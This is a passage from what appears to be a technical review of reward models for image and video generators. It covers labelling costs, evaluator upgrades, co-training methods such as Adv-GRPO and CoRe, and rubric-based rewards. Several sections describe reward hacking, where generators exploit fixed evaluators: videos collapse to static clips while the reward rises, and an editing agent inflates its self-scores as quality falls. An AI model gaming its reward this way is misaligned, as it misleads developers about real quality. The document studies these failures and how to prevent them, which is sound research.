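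Other projects relied on people to check the labels. Quality inspectors checked every ImageReward annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling, and collecting the dataset took two months. For HPDv3++, group leaders inspected the labels and technical staff checked samples of them before the automatic filter ran.

### Hours of labelling

Annotators produced about 309,000 raw pairs for HPDv3++. At an assumed 30 seconds each, that is about 2,575 hours, or 16 people working full-time for four weeks, not counting any checking. The researchers removed duplicates, unsuitable prompts and pairs that failed the automatic filter, which left about 212,000 pairs, or about 44 seconds of labelling per remaining pair. They don't report how many pairs each step removed.

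The estimate leaves out groups of images that annotators looked at but could not tell apart. If they judged all 185,401 prompts on both criteria, they looked at about 371,000 groups, and counting all of them would add roughly 500 hours to the estimate.

The assumed 30 seconds is the weakest part of the estimate, because reported times vary widely. Annotators took 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average for two example pairs that Ma and colleagues describe. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 52.7 seconds for an overall choice between two images. At that speed, the HPDv3++ labels would have taken about 4,500 hours. Picking the best and worst of six images should take longer than choosing between two, so the total could well be higher than 2,575 hours.

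The same arithmetic gives a much larger figure for HPDv3. At 5.7 to 9.6 seconds per judgement, the 652,000 pairs would have taken between 9,400 and 33,000 hours, depending on how many people judged each one. Pairs that annotators disagreed on would add to that.

### Whether detailed labels are worth the price

A developer can also ask annotators for more than an overall preference. Collins and colleagues asked which of two images was more distorted, bright, captivating, photorealistic, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. Average answer times ranged from 12.8 seconds for "funny" to 56.1 seconds for "distorted". All eight questions together took 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall choice. The "funny" question added very little information, since people were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6% of their answers.

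Collins and colleagues tested whether such detail improves a reward model, using about 5,000 images that people had rated for satisfaction. One reward model learned directly from the average ratings. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and combined them into a rating. The direct model predicted ratings of new images better, although it needed only one label per image.

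However, the attribute labels came from AI models, and errors in them may have made the detailed reward models perform worse. The direct model's lead also nearly disappeared in a second comparison. Collins and colleagues picked 194 pairs of newly generated images on which the direct and detailed models disagreed, and asked three people to judge each pair. The judges preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

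Detailed labels did help in an artificial test where Collins and colleagues set a fixed rule for what made an image good, based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes beat one trained only on the final judgment. Adding other attributes made little difference, and using only irrelevant ones lowered accuracy sharply. Buying detailed labels is therefore risky unless the developer already knows what the current evaluator gets wrong.

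### Training and running the evaluator

The 16 GPU-hours for HPSv3++ cover one pass over 191,466 pairs. They exclude the second stage, for which the paper gives no time, and any failed attempts. There can be many of these. ImageReward overfitted quickly and was sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so Xu and colleagues had to try many combinations. Ma and colleagues used 48 A800 GPUs to train HPSv3 for two passes over 1.5 million pairs, but they do not say how long this took.

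Developers also have to generate the images. Qwen-Image made more than 1.1 million for HPDv3++, at 25 denoising steps each. For the second stage, the researchers trained SDXL and FLUX.1-dev by reinforcement learning for up to 1,000 steps, with the first-stage reward model as evaluator, solely to collect images from different points in training. That is twice as long as the runs in which they later tested the finished HPSv3++. An evaluator that takes the generator's training stage into account takes a lot of compute to build because its training data comes from other training runs.

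During training, the evaluator must score every image the generator makes. HPSv2 uses a CLIP network with about 1 billion parameters, while HPSv3 uses a VLM with 7 billion and HPSv3++ uses one with 8 billion. The largest evaluator in *RewardDance* has 26 billion parameters, and the largest in *PromptEcho* has 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes of GPU memory and a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64. Each GPU that Ma and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes.

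The HPSv3 and HPSv3++ papers give no scoring speeds, but parameter counts allow a rough estimate. The computation a network does on each small piece of an image is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, so ten denoising steps take about as much computation as one pass through a network with 120 billion. If an evaluator processes a similar number of pieces and scores the image in one pass, a CLIP model adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate the image, and an 8-billion-parameter VLM adds about 7%. The upgrade multiplies the evaluator's computation by eight but adds little to the total for the whole run.

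A VLM that answers a list of questions takes far more compute. Ban and colleagues generated about 18 questions per prompt. If an 8-billion-parameter VLM made a separate pass for each question, checking an image would take more compute than generating it. Processing the image once and reusing the result for every question would avoid much of this computation.

### Retraining the generator

A better reward model can improve a generator only after the developer trains the generator against it, and that training may need new settings. In the HPSv3++ experiments, the cap on each update was ten times looser for Qwen-Image than for FLUX.1-dev and SDXL. More aggressive settings made reward hacking more likely with both the old and new reward models, while gentler ones made the benefit of the upgrade harder to see. A developer may therefore need several runs to find settings that show the benefit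 without causing reward hacking.

Continuing to train the current generator on a new reward avoids repeating its earlier training, but the generator can lose what it learned from earlier rewards. *Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measures this loss on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three rewards in turn: the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and a reward for images that compress well. Each reward was used to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while the original network and the earlier adapters stayed frozen.

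The paper's remedy, Reward Incremental Distillation (RID), keeps a second copy of the generator whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the original's. RID penalizes the generator when its image differs from the copy's at the last denoising step. Because the copy runs for only one step in 50, training takes about 1% longer.

The table shows one sequence of rewards, with results for ordinary training before the slash and for RID after it. FID measures how far the generated images as a whole are from real photographs, so lower is better.

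| Latest reward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 5.23 | 0.259 | 71.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.07 / 6.03 | 0.257 / 0.267 | 85.5 / 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 5.79 / 5.94 | 0.282 / 0.276 | 89.7 / 80.0 |
| Compressibility | 4.98 / 5.55 | 0.249 / 0.272 | 104.9 / 80.3 |

Ordinary training on all three rewards in sequence left the generator with lower aesthetic and HPSv2 scores than it started with. Freezing the earlier adapters did not prevent this, because the image depends on all the adapters together. RID kept part of the aesthetic gain and most of the HPSv2 gain. Across all six orders of the rewards, it avoided about three-quarters of the average rise in FID, although its average aesthetic score was slightly lower (5.55 versus 5.62).

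Not all of this damage is forgetting. In the sequence shown, FID rose by 33 points under ordinary training, and 14 of those points came from training on the first reward, when the generator had no earlier reward to forget. The two methods also used different settings, with a learning rate 20 times lower for RID, though the paper reports that ordinary training did worse at RID's settings.

The three rewards also conflict more than two versions of one evaluator would. The compressibility reward favours plain images, which the aesthetic predictor tends to score lower. The step from the aesthetic predictor to HPSv2 is closer to a real upgrade. In that step, ordinary training lost a third of its aesthetic gain, while RID lost about a ninth. Switching from HPSv2 to HPSv3 might erase even less of the earlier gain, since both are meant to predict the same human preferences.

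A simpler alternative did almost as well as RID. The researchers trained three copies of the generator, each on a different reward, and averaged their parameters. The averaged model had an aesthetic score of 5.56 and an HPSv2 score of 0.275, compared with RID's averages of 5.55 and 0.277, but its images compressed less well. A developer with a new evaluator could try training a copy of the generator on it and averaging the two models' parameters, though the researchers didn't test this for successive versions of an evaluator.

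The paper's training times give a rough idea of the compute needed to repeat a run. Each epoch took about 10 minutes on two A100 GPUs. The aesthetic reward needed 10 epochs, or a little over 3 GPU-hours, and HPSv2 needed 120, or about 40 GPU-hours. These runs used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is small by current standards, so the same training on a recent generator would take much more compute.

### Comparing scores across versions

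Scores from different versions of an evaluator can't be compared directly. In the experiment above, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.259 under HPSv2. On HPSv3's own benchmark, FLUX.1-dev scores 10.43 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores −0.24. Training does not fix where zero falls on the scale, and the size of the difference that one point represents can also change between versions.

If an upgrade changed only the zero point and the unit of the scores, developers could convert old scores with anchor images, a fixed set that they score with both versions. Suppose two anchors score 2 and 4 with the old version and 5 and 9 with the new one. The conversion is then new = 2 × old + 1, and an old score of 3 becomes 7.

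The scoring unit can change by different amounts for different images. The first stage of retraining for HPSv3++ doubled the spread of scores on Qwen-Image pictures but widened it by only 3% on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A conversion based on Stable Diffusion anchors would be badly wrong for Qwen-Image, so developers would have to keep adding images from new generators to the anchor set. Even then, an upgrade is usually meant to change some rankings, and no formula can convert the scores exactly if the two versions rank the anchors differently.

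HPSv3++ scores also depend on a value the developer enters for the training stage. In the reinforcement-learning runs, this value went from 0.3 to 1.0. Even two scores from the same version are comparable only if the developer entered the same value for both.

A more reliable fix is to score the old images again with the new evaluator. The HPSv3 benchmark has 132,000 images from 11 generators, and a reward model needs only one pass per image. Rescoring works only if someone has kept the images or can generate them again. It also introduces the new evaluator's errors, which can be more frequent on older images, as they were for HPSv3++.

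Developers can instead keep the old evaluator and use it to score new images if they have their own copy. They can't rely on this with a hosted model, such as the GPT-4o judge that Hong and colleagues used, because the provider can change or withdraw it.

Having people compare the two generators' images directly avoids the problem. If all 12 annotators in the HPSv3++ study judged all 100 prompts, they made 1,200 judgements, which would take about 18 hours at 52.7 seconds each. This is less than 1% of the estimated labelling time for HPDv3++.

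Public voting can also evaluate released generators without relying on the reward models used to train them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 Elo points over version 2.5.

Elo ratings can also change. In December 2025, OpenAI's top entry on LMArena's (now Arena's) *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) was rated 1264 from 8,871 votes. A month later, its top entry was rated 1238 from 45,800 votes. If both entries are the same generator, as the vote counts suggest, its rating fell by 26 points, more than the published margins of error of 7 and 4 points would explain. It is therefore safest to compare ratings within one edition of the leaderboard.

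### Cheaper labels

Labelling costs could fall sharply if developers used votes that people cast anyway. LMArena had 3,239,761 text-to-image votes on 12 October 2025. By 19 January 2026, the total had grown by more than a million, or about 10,400 votes a day. At that rate, visitors cast as many votes in three weeks as there are pairs in HPDv3++.

These votes are less useful for training than one might expect from their number. Visitors compare images from different generators, whereas reinforcement learning compares images from a single one. The votes are also spread unevenly, with one Google generator's images appearing in 717,212 of them, about 17% of the total. Voting on a generator's images can't begin until the site offers that generator, so the votes come too late to guide that version's training.

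Midjourney users' picks don't have the first problem, because each user compares images from one generator. The HPSv3 training data includes 150,000 pairs from this source. But each pick reflects one person's taste and lacks the repeated judgements that made the other labels reliable.

Smaller samples can also reduce costs. Halving ImageReward's training prompts to 4,000 lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, and cutting them to 1,000 lowered it by two points. The losses may look small because noisy labels left little room to improve. These results also do not show how many pairs a reward model would need to learn about a new generator's images.

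Methods that rewrite an evaluator's instructions need even fewer labels. ArtifactReward used about 200 labelled images, and RewardHarness used 100 examples. Samples this small make progress hard to measure. On 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a real improvement of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

AI labelling removes most of the human work, and a reward computed from the generator itself would need no labels at all. The main risk with AI labels is systematic error. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but if the labelling model favours saturated colours, a larger dataset will reinforce that preference. Comparing a sample of AI labels with human judgements can reveal such a bias with modest effort. At the speeds in Ma and colleagues' examples, collecting nine judgements on each of 1,000 pairs would take about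 14 to 24 hours. If the agreement rate were 80%, its standard error would be about 1.3 points.

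## Updating the evaluator while the generator trains

Upgrading the evaluator between training runs still leaves it fixed during each run, and a generator can drift a long way within a few hundred updates. In co-training, developers alternate between updating the evaluator and the generator within a single run. The evaluator trains for a few steps on the generator's latest output, then the generator trains against the updated evaluator. He and colleagues' method, GARDO, updates the reference model but not the evaluator, so it is not co-training.

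People cannot label new images every few training steps, so an evaluator trained alongside the generator has to learn from something other than fresh human labels. Its training data determines which distinctions it learns to make.

### Real or generated, better or worse

One option is to train the evaluator to tell the generator's images from a set of reference images. Such an evaluator is a discriminator, an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool one. The usual loss is:

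loss = −log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

R is the evaluator's score, between 0 and 1. If a reference image scores 0.8 and a generated one 0.3, the loss is 0.58. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.81. Nobody has to label the images, because the developer knows where each one came from.

These labels contain no information about quality. If the two sets are the same size, the loss is lowest when an image's score equals the share of references among images of its kind. If clean lettering appears in nine reference images for every generated one, images with clean lettering should score 0.9, and the generator learns to produce more of them. If bent tennis rackets are equally common in both sets, images containing them score 0.5 and training does not correct the fault. A harmless pattern in the generated images, such as placing every subject in the centre, lowers the score as much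 as a real fault would. Once the generator's images match the references, every image scores 0.5 and the scores can no longer guide training.

The alternative is to train the evaluator on preference pairs to learn which of two images is better. It can then rank two generated images, so it still provides a training signal when both look real. But preference pairs need labels, and the labels available during a run are usually for older images. The main co-training methods combine the two approaches in different ways.

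### Reference images as the standard

Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, starts with PickScore, an evaluator trained to tell better images from worse ones, and retrains it to classify images as "real" or "generated". The generator, Stable Diffusion 3, trains as in Flow-GRPO, with 16 images per prompt. Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, supplied eight reference images per prompt.

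During training, the method tracks the average scores of the generated images and the references. PickScore stays fixed while the references score higher. When the generated images overtake them, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, using the discriminator loss.

This rule depends on the references being better than the generated images. If the generated images were actually better, the rule would still trigger a correction, and PickScore would learn to give them lower scores. The rule also misses any hacking that leaves the generated images scoring below the references. The threshold may be easy to reach, since existing reward models give many high-quality references low scores. The supplement to *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that generated images outscored the references throughout training. If this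 includes the PickScore run, the evaluator was being updated the whole time, and the updates never made the references score higher than the generated images.

Another version of Adv-GRPO does without a preference model. It uses DINOv2, a vision network that learned general features from unlabelled images. DINOv2 itself does not change. A small scoring layer on top of it learns to separate references from generated images, taking ten training steps for each step of the generator. It scores the image as a whole and a random selection of small patches, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so that both composition and fine texture count. Its loss has a different form:

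loss = max(0, 1 − h(reference)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated))

Here h is the layer's score, which can be any number. A reference that scores 1.2 adds nothing to the loss, while a generated image that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. Training therefore pushes the scores of references up to 1 and those of generated images down to −1, but no further.

The scoring layer receives the image without the prompt, so it cannot check whether the two match. Even so, training against it raised Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score from 61% to 69% and its text accuracy from 59% to 69%. Qwen-Image made the reference images for specific prompts, so clean letters and complete objects were probably more common in them than in Stable Diffusion 3's images. The scoring layer could then reward both features without access to the prompt.

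A text reader follows a fixed rule and cannot learn from references. For lettering, the paper leaves the reader unchanged and adds a second reward, the CLIP similarity between each image and a reference. The paper reports these results under the name Adv-GRPO, although this method is not co-training.

### What the human judges compared

Experts chose the better of two images on aesthetics, quality and faithfulness to the prompt. The table lists Adv-GRPO's win rates from the paper's results section.

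| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Opponent | Criterion | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore, updated | Untrained generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text reader and similarity, both fixed | Flow-GRPO with text reader | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text reader and similarity, both fixed | Untrained generator | Faithfulness | 77.6% |
| DINO, updated | Untrained generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
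| DINO, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The 70.0% and 72.4% win rates come from separate training runs with different evaluators, opponents and criteria, but the abstract of *The Image as Its Own Reward* presents them together as if they described one system. The paper's introduction also gives the 70.0% as the win rate for aesthetics instead of quality. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) combines the two figures into a win rate of over 70% against both Flow-GRPO and the untrained generator.

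The highest win rate for a co-trained evaluator, 93.5%, is largely due to a weak opponent, a generator that had exploited PickScore. The comparison with fixed PickScore is more informative. The two generators had almost equal PickScores, 22.78 with evaluator updates and 22.82 without, but the experts preferred the images from the run with updates. Updating the evaluator therefore seems to have led the generator to better images among those that PickScore rates equally highly. According to the paper, image quality still tended to fall below the untrained generator's, so the updates did not remove PickScore's bias.

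The size of the study is unclear. The main text reports 12,000 judgements, from 12 experts on 100 prompts in each of ten comparisons, but the supplement describes 300, from three experts on each of 100 questions in total. If each prompt is conservatively counted as one independent judgement, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 prompts per comparison. With only ten, the standard error is about 14 points, and 70% could easily be due to chance. The reported percentages fit the larger study better, since 93.5% is impossible with 300 judgements unless some were ties.

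The competing model in these comparisons also seems to have been trained without a KL penalty. A separate test added the penalty, and PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.84, but the experts did not judge those images. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer images produced with an updated evaluator to those produced with a fixed evaluator and a well-chosen penalty.

### How much comes from Qwen-Image?

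Adv-GRPO might work mainly by copying a stronger generator, since Qwen-Image made its reference images. In the human study by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen-Image's pictures matched their prompts far more often than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's. Moving the weaker generator towards the stronger one should improve it regardless of how the evaluator works.

The simplest way to copy is supervised training, presumably on the same references. It raised text accuracy to 68%, almost the same as the DINO version's 69%, so the gain in lettering could come entirely from the references. But the experts preferred the DINO version's images to the supervised ones more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality, so how the generator learns from the references matters too.

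The comparison with fixed DINO similarity comes closest to isolating the effect of updating the evaluator. Both runs used DINO features and Qwen-Image references, but one used a fixed similarity measure as the reward, while the other kept training its scoring layer. The updated version won 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. However, the similarity reward also penalises good images whose composition differs from the reference's, so the updates aren't the only difference between the runs. A fairer test would train the scoring layer first and then leave it fixed.

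The reference images determine what Adv-GRPO treats as good. When the researchers replaced them with anime or science-fiction images, the generator learned that style. Collecting references can take little work, since a set of 200 raised DINO similarity from 0.592 to 0.621, at least as much as larger sets did. But a team whose generator already matches Qwen-Image would need better references, such as professional photographs or images from a newer generator. With co-training, that team would not need to upgrade the reward model, but its reference set could go out of date in the same way.

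### A fixed reward on a video generator

The most detailed measurements of a fixed and an updated evaluator on the same generator come from video. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their evaluator scores the noisy, compressed form of a video, which avoids the computation needed to produce finished frames. *AdvDMD* (2026) makes a similar change to Adv-GRPO for image generators that need only a few denoising steps, and describes the new version as using less computation and judging content better.

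Su and colleagues argue that this saving makes reward hacking easier. Small changes to the compressed video can raise the score without visibly changing the result, and nobody normally looks at the intermediate stages. The gradient also has a short path from the score back to the generator, because the evaluator is a small scoring head attached to the generator's eighth block.

They first trained the head on preference pairs and then kept it fixed. With no other restraint, the videos began to blur by step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. In another run, they added a flow-matching anchor, a term in the training objective that ties the generator to real videos by continuing its ordinary training on them. The next table shows that run. The motion score is the share of 72 test videos that VBench, an automated benchmark, classifies as moving.

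| Step | Training reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Evaluator's score for real videos | Evaluator's score for generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20 while the reward rose. Subject consistency, which measures whether the main subject looks the same from frame to frame, rose from 96.35 to 97.59, but only because a still video is perfectly consistent. The generated videos also clustered in a region of the evaluator's feature space where it had no training examples and gave uniformly high scores.

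The evaluator scored generated videos above real ones even before training began. Either it was already scoring the videos wrongly, or some of the real ones were worse than those Wan2.1 generated. The second possibility would weaken any method that uses the real videos as its standard.

The most accurate fixed evaluator outlasted less accurate ones, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences. Su and colleagues compared scoring heads attached to four different blocks, counting the generator updates before the motion score fell below 30. The head on block 8 predicted preferences best (76.4% accuracy) and lasted 850 updates. The head on block 16 was 71.6% accurate and lasted 290, while the least accurate head (68.2%) lasted 420.

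### One cycle of CoRe

Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, keeps retraining the scoring head. Each cycle uses a prompt with two real videos, one labelled better than the other:

1. The generator makes a new video for the prompt, and the method adds noise to the two real videos until all three are equally noisy.
2. The scoring head takes a training step on the three videos. These two stages run ten times, with a fresh generated video each time.
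3. The generator takes one step against the refreshed head.
4. The method updates a running average of the generator's parameters, which serves as the final model.

The loss for the scoring head combines both kinds of learning:

loss = softplus(s_generated − s_good) + 0.5 · softplus(s_bad − s_good)

Here s is a video's score and softplus(x) is log(1 + e^x). Each term is a Bradley-Terry loss in another notation. Together they train the head to score the good real video above both the generated one (the s_generated term) and the bad one (the s_bad term). If the scores are 1 for the good video, 0.5 for the generated one and 0 for the bad one, the loss is 0.47 + 0.5 · 0.31, or about 0.63.

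Because the head also trains on bad real videos, it has to keep separating good real videos from bad ones, even when generated videos become hard to spot. Otherwise, it could succeed by finding harmless traces of the generator, and its score would measure only realism. However, the loss never compares two generated videos, or a generated video with a bad real one. It always treats the generated video as worse than the good real one, even if a person would disagree.

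The generator's objective has three parts. The first is the relative gap, which penalises a generated video only if it scores below the good real video for the same prompt. If the real video scores 1 and the generated one scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.6. If the generated one scores 1.3, the penalty is zero, so the generator gains nothing by pushing the score higher. The second part is the kernel anchor, which pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one. The third is the flow-matching anchor from the earlier run.

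### Why updating alone was not enough

Su and colleagues also tested an unanchored version, which kept updating the scoring head but gave the generator an absolute target score of 0.9 and left out the kernel anchor. The table compares this version with CoRe. The average covers six VBench measures, including background consistency and smoothness, which the table omits.

| Training | Step | Motion | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency | Average |
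|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Fixed evaluator | 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 64.17 | 96.92 | 80.60 |
| Updated, unanchored | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 59.56 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| Updated, unanchored | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 64.03 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

The unanchored version first produced more motion and then collapsed into nearly static videos, as the generator had with a fixed evaluator. The collapse seems to have come from the target score of 0.9. The scoring head barely distinguished real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target, and every update pushed it further. The relative gap, in contrast, was zero in 44% of the generator's steps.

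In a more controlled test, several versions started from the same partly trained generator. With the absolute target, the motion score ended at 56.9. The relative gap kept it at 69.4, and adding the kernel anchor raised it to 81.9 or 84.7, depending on the anchor's strength. All versions updated the evaluator, so the differences came from how the generator used the score.

CoRe finished below the untrained generator on imaging quality, subject consistency and smoothness (97.61 compared with 98.66). Its overall average is higher only because of its motion score. Without that score, CoRe averages 83.5 and the untrained generator 84.1. Su and colleagues trace some of the losses to the real videos used in training. The generator copies their camera and object movement, which makes subjects less consistent, and it also seems to pick up the lower image quality of the 480p clips.

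The paper's tables are also inconsistent. An appendix lists two runs of the full method at step 600 whose scores average about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the untrained generator. If the appendix describes the same model as the main results, most of CoRe's advantage disappears. The motion score for the fixed evaluator at step 500 is 54.17 in one table, 67.06 in another and 68.1 in a third. A separate summary of VBench scores shows a modest gain, from 83.96 to 84.92. The evaluation did not include human judges.

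CoRe's generator also had fewer updates in which to collapse. The unanchored run trained only the scoring head for its first 200 steps, so its generator had received 550 updates by step 750. CoRe's schedule includes 300 steps for the head alone, which leaves at most 300 generator updates by step 600. After 200 updates at the same learning rate, the unanchored generator still averaged 82.67. A longer run is needed to tell whether the anchors prevent the collapse or only delay it.

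The whole procedure took only about two hours on four H100 GPUs, because the evaluator's steps train just the small scoring head.

Su and colleagues argue that retraining the evaluator in separate rounds, as in Wolf and colleagues' work on language models, is too slow when a generator starts producing outputs outside the evaluator's coverage within a few hundred updates. Their runs with a fixed evaluator support this for evaluators that score compressed video. Reward models that score finished pictures can remain useful for longer. In the FLUX.1-dev run with HPSv3++, for example, the GenEval score kept rising until step 400.

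### A static judge compared with an updated one

Co-training can also work without reference images if the evaluator keeps training on labelled examples. In *JarvisEvo*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a photo-editing agent on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent receives a photograph and an instruction, chooses settings for Adobe Lightroom's tools, and looks at the result. It then scores its own edit from 1 to 5, so the same network is both the editor and the evaluator.

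While training as an editor, the agent makes four edits of each photograph and scores each one itself. Part of an edit's reward is the share of the other three edits that it outscores, so scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0 give 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for that part. The editor's loss excludes the text of the self-assessment, because otherwise the agent could increase its reward by learning to write higher scores.

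As evaluator, the agent scores finished edits from a labelled collection. Its reward is close to 1 for a score that matches the label, 0.61 for an error of half a point and 0.14 for an error of a full point. Training on these rewards is meant to keep its scoring standards steady while its editing changes.

To test whether updating the evaluator helps, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a static external judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the next table, the overall score is GPT-4o's rating from 0 to 10, and the pixel error measures the distance from a target edit.

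| Training | Overall score | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 8.26 | 9.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, self-scores, no evaluator updates | 7.78 | 12.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, static Gemini judge | 8.14 | 10.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, updated evaluator | 8.54 | 8.25 |

With the static judge, the agent ended slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, which is reward hacking even in the stricter sense. The timing also fits reward hacking. The agent's scores for its own edits rose almost identically in both runs early in training, but later they kept climbing in the run with Gemini while the quality of the edits fell behind.

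But the two runs differ in their labels as well as their updates. In one, the agent learned to match Gemini's raw scores for its new edits, and in the other it learned from labels that people had checked. Training a judge on the checked labels and then keeping it fixed would separate the benefit of better labels from that of continual updating, but Lin and colleagues don't report this experiment. The result also comes from an agent that chooses tool settings, which has fewer ways to exploit an evaluator than a generator that produces every pixel.

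### A judge that learns from its own records

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImageRSI*, propose a slower cycle in which only the judge learns. The system sends a prompt to a generator whose parameters never change. A VLM judge scores the image on five criteria and describes any defects, and the system rewrites the prompt to correct them, up to twice. The judge then improves between rounds of data collection:

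1. The system collects images and repair attempts under the current judge.
2. A separate model writes scores and reasons for a selection of these images.
3. The judge trains on the scores and reasons, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.
4. After a test, the new judge replaces the old one, and collection starts again.

Han and colleagues ran the training cycle only once, and they state that the gains from repeating it have not yet been evaluated. Their experiment is therefore closer to an upgrade between training runs than to co-training, although the system itself produced the new data.

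The single upgrade clearly improved results on MindBench, a set of 500 requests that call for knowledge or reasoning. With the untrained judge, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, 38.6% of images met every requirement. This rose to 44.8% after the judge's imitation training and 48.2% after its reinforcement learning. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the figure was 44.2%, but chance could explain the gap between that and 48.2%. The researchers also wrote many of the trained judge's training requests to follow MindBench's categories, which may have given it an advantage.

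If the cycle did repeat, errors could build up in two ways. The judge determines which images the system accepts and which it tries to repair, so its blind spots affect the next judge's training data. And if the model that writes the labels is biased, every new judge learns that bias.

### What ties a moving evaluator to people's judgement

Updating a reward model can make it lose its agreement with people unless something in the updates preserves it, while a fixed model keeps its initial agreement, at least on the images it was trained on. The updates in Adv-GRPO's PickScore version use no human preference data, so PickScore retains what it learned about human preferences only because most of its layers are frozen and the updates are small. The DINO model was not trained on human preferences to begin with, and people influence that version only by choosing the reference images.

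CoRe has a stronger link, since every update of the scoring head repeats the comparison between a good and a bad real video. The pairs come from an existing dataset, VideoDPO, and the paper doesn't explain who or what labelled them. In JarvisEvo, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the labelled edits, and three human reviewers inspected those that passed an automatic filter. The updated evaluator therefore learned largely from the same model as the static judge it outperformed, with human checking added. The link is weakest in ImageRSI, where one model labelled the judge's data and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed whether the final images met the requirements.

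None of the four methods collects human labels on new output during training. Adv-GRPO and CoRe do show the evaluator new images or videos, but label them only as generated. If the generator starts to make two kinds of picture that no labelled example resembles, these updates cannot teach the evaluator which kind people prefer. Developers would need new preference pairs for that, though perhaps fewer than for a full upgrade.

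Developers can detect a loss of agreement by testing the evaluator on the same human-labelled pairs before and after co-training. Neither the Adv-GRPO paper nor the CoRe paper reports such a test. Lin and colleagues tested their finished agent on 200 labelled edits, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human-checked ones was 0.72, compared with 0.47 for the VLM they started from. The average error of ImageRSI's judge fell from 0.60 to 0.40 points on 90 images, but the labels used to measure it came from a teacher model.

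Co-training also makes the reward curve useless as a measure of progress. In CoRe, the average scores of real and generated videos stay almost equal throughout training, which would happen whether the generator was improving or the generator and evaluator were both drifting. Developers still need a test that does not change when the evaluator does.

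## Changing the evaluator by rewriting its criteria

Co-training changes an evaluator's parameters. When the evaluator is a VLM, a developer can instead edit its written instructions on what to judge. ArtifactReward worked this way, with a single question about unrealistic artefacts. A rubric expands the instructions to a list of criteria or yes/no questions.

*RubricRL* (2025) describes the basic method. A language model reads a prompt, proposes criteria in several attempts, and keeps the ten it rates most important. A VLM then gives an image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the average, so an image that meets eight of the ten gets 0.8. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on a recent generator, describes a similar rubric. A model writes it from the prompt alone, before any image exists, and the same criteria apply to every image in a group.

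Editing a rubric requires no new preference pairs or training, but someone has to know which criteria to write, and the VLM has to be able to apply them.

### Criteria that age and criteria that do not

The standards for counting objects and spelling words stay the same as generators improve, but the standard for photorealism changes. People who have seen better generators notice waxy skin or odd lighting that they would once have overlooked, so an image that passed for a photograph in 2022 might not pass now. Taste in colour and composition changes too. If a rubric just says "photorealistic", the VLM applies whatever standard it learned in training, which becomes outdated as the VLM gets older. WeLM-Image uses its rubric for how well an image matches its prompt, and trains separate rewards for aesthetics and naturalness.

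A criterion can stay correct and still become useless for training. If all eight images in a group contain three cups, the question about cups adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the group advantages. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, draws a related distinction between broad criteria such as following instructions, which stay relevant, and detailed checklist items, whose usefulness depends on what the model can currently do.

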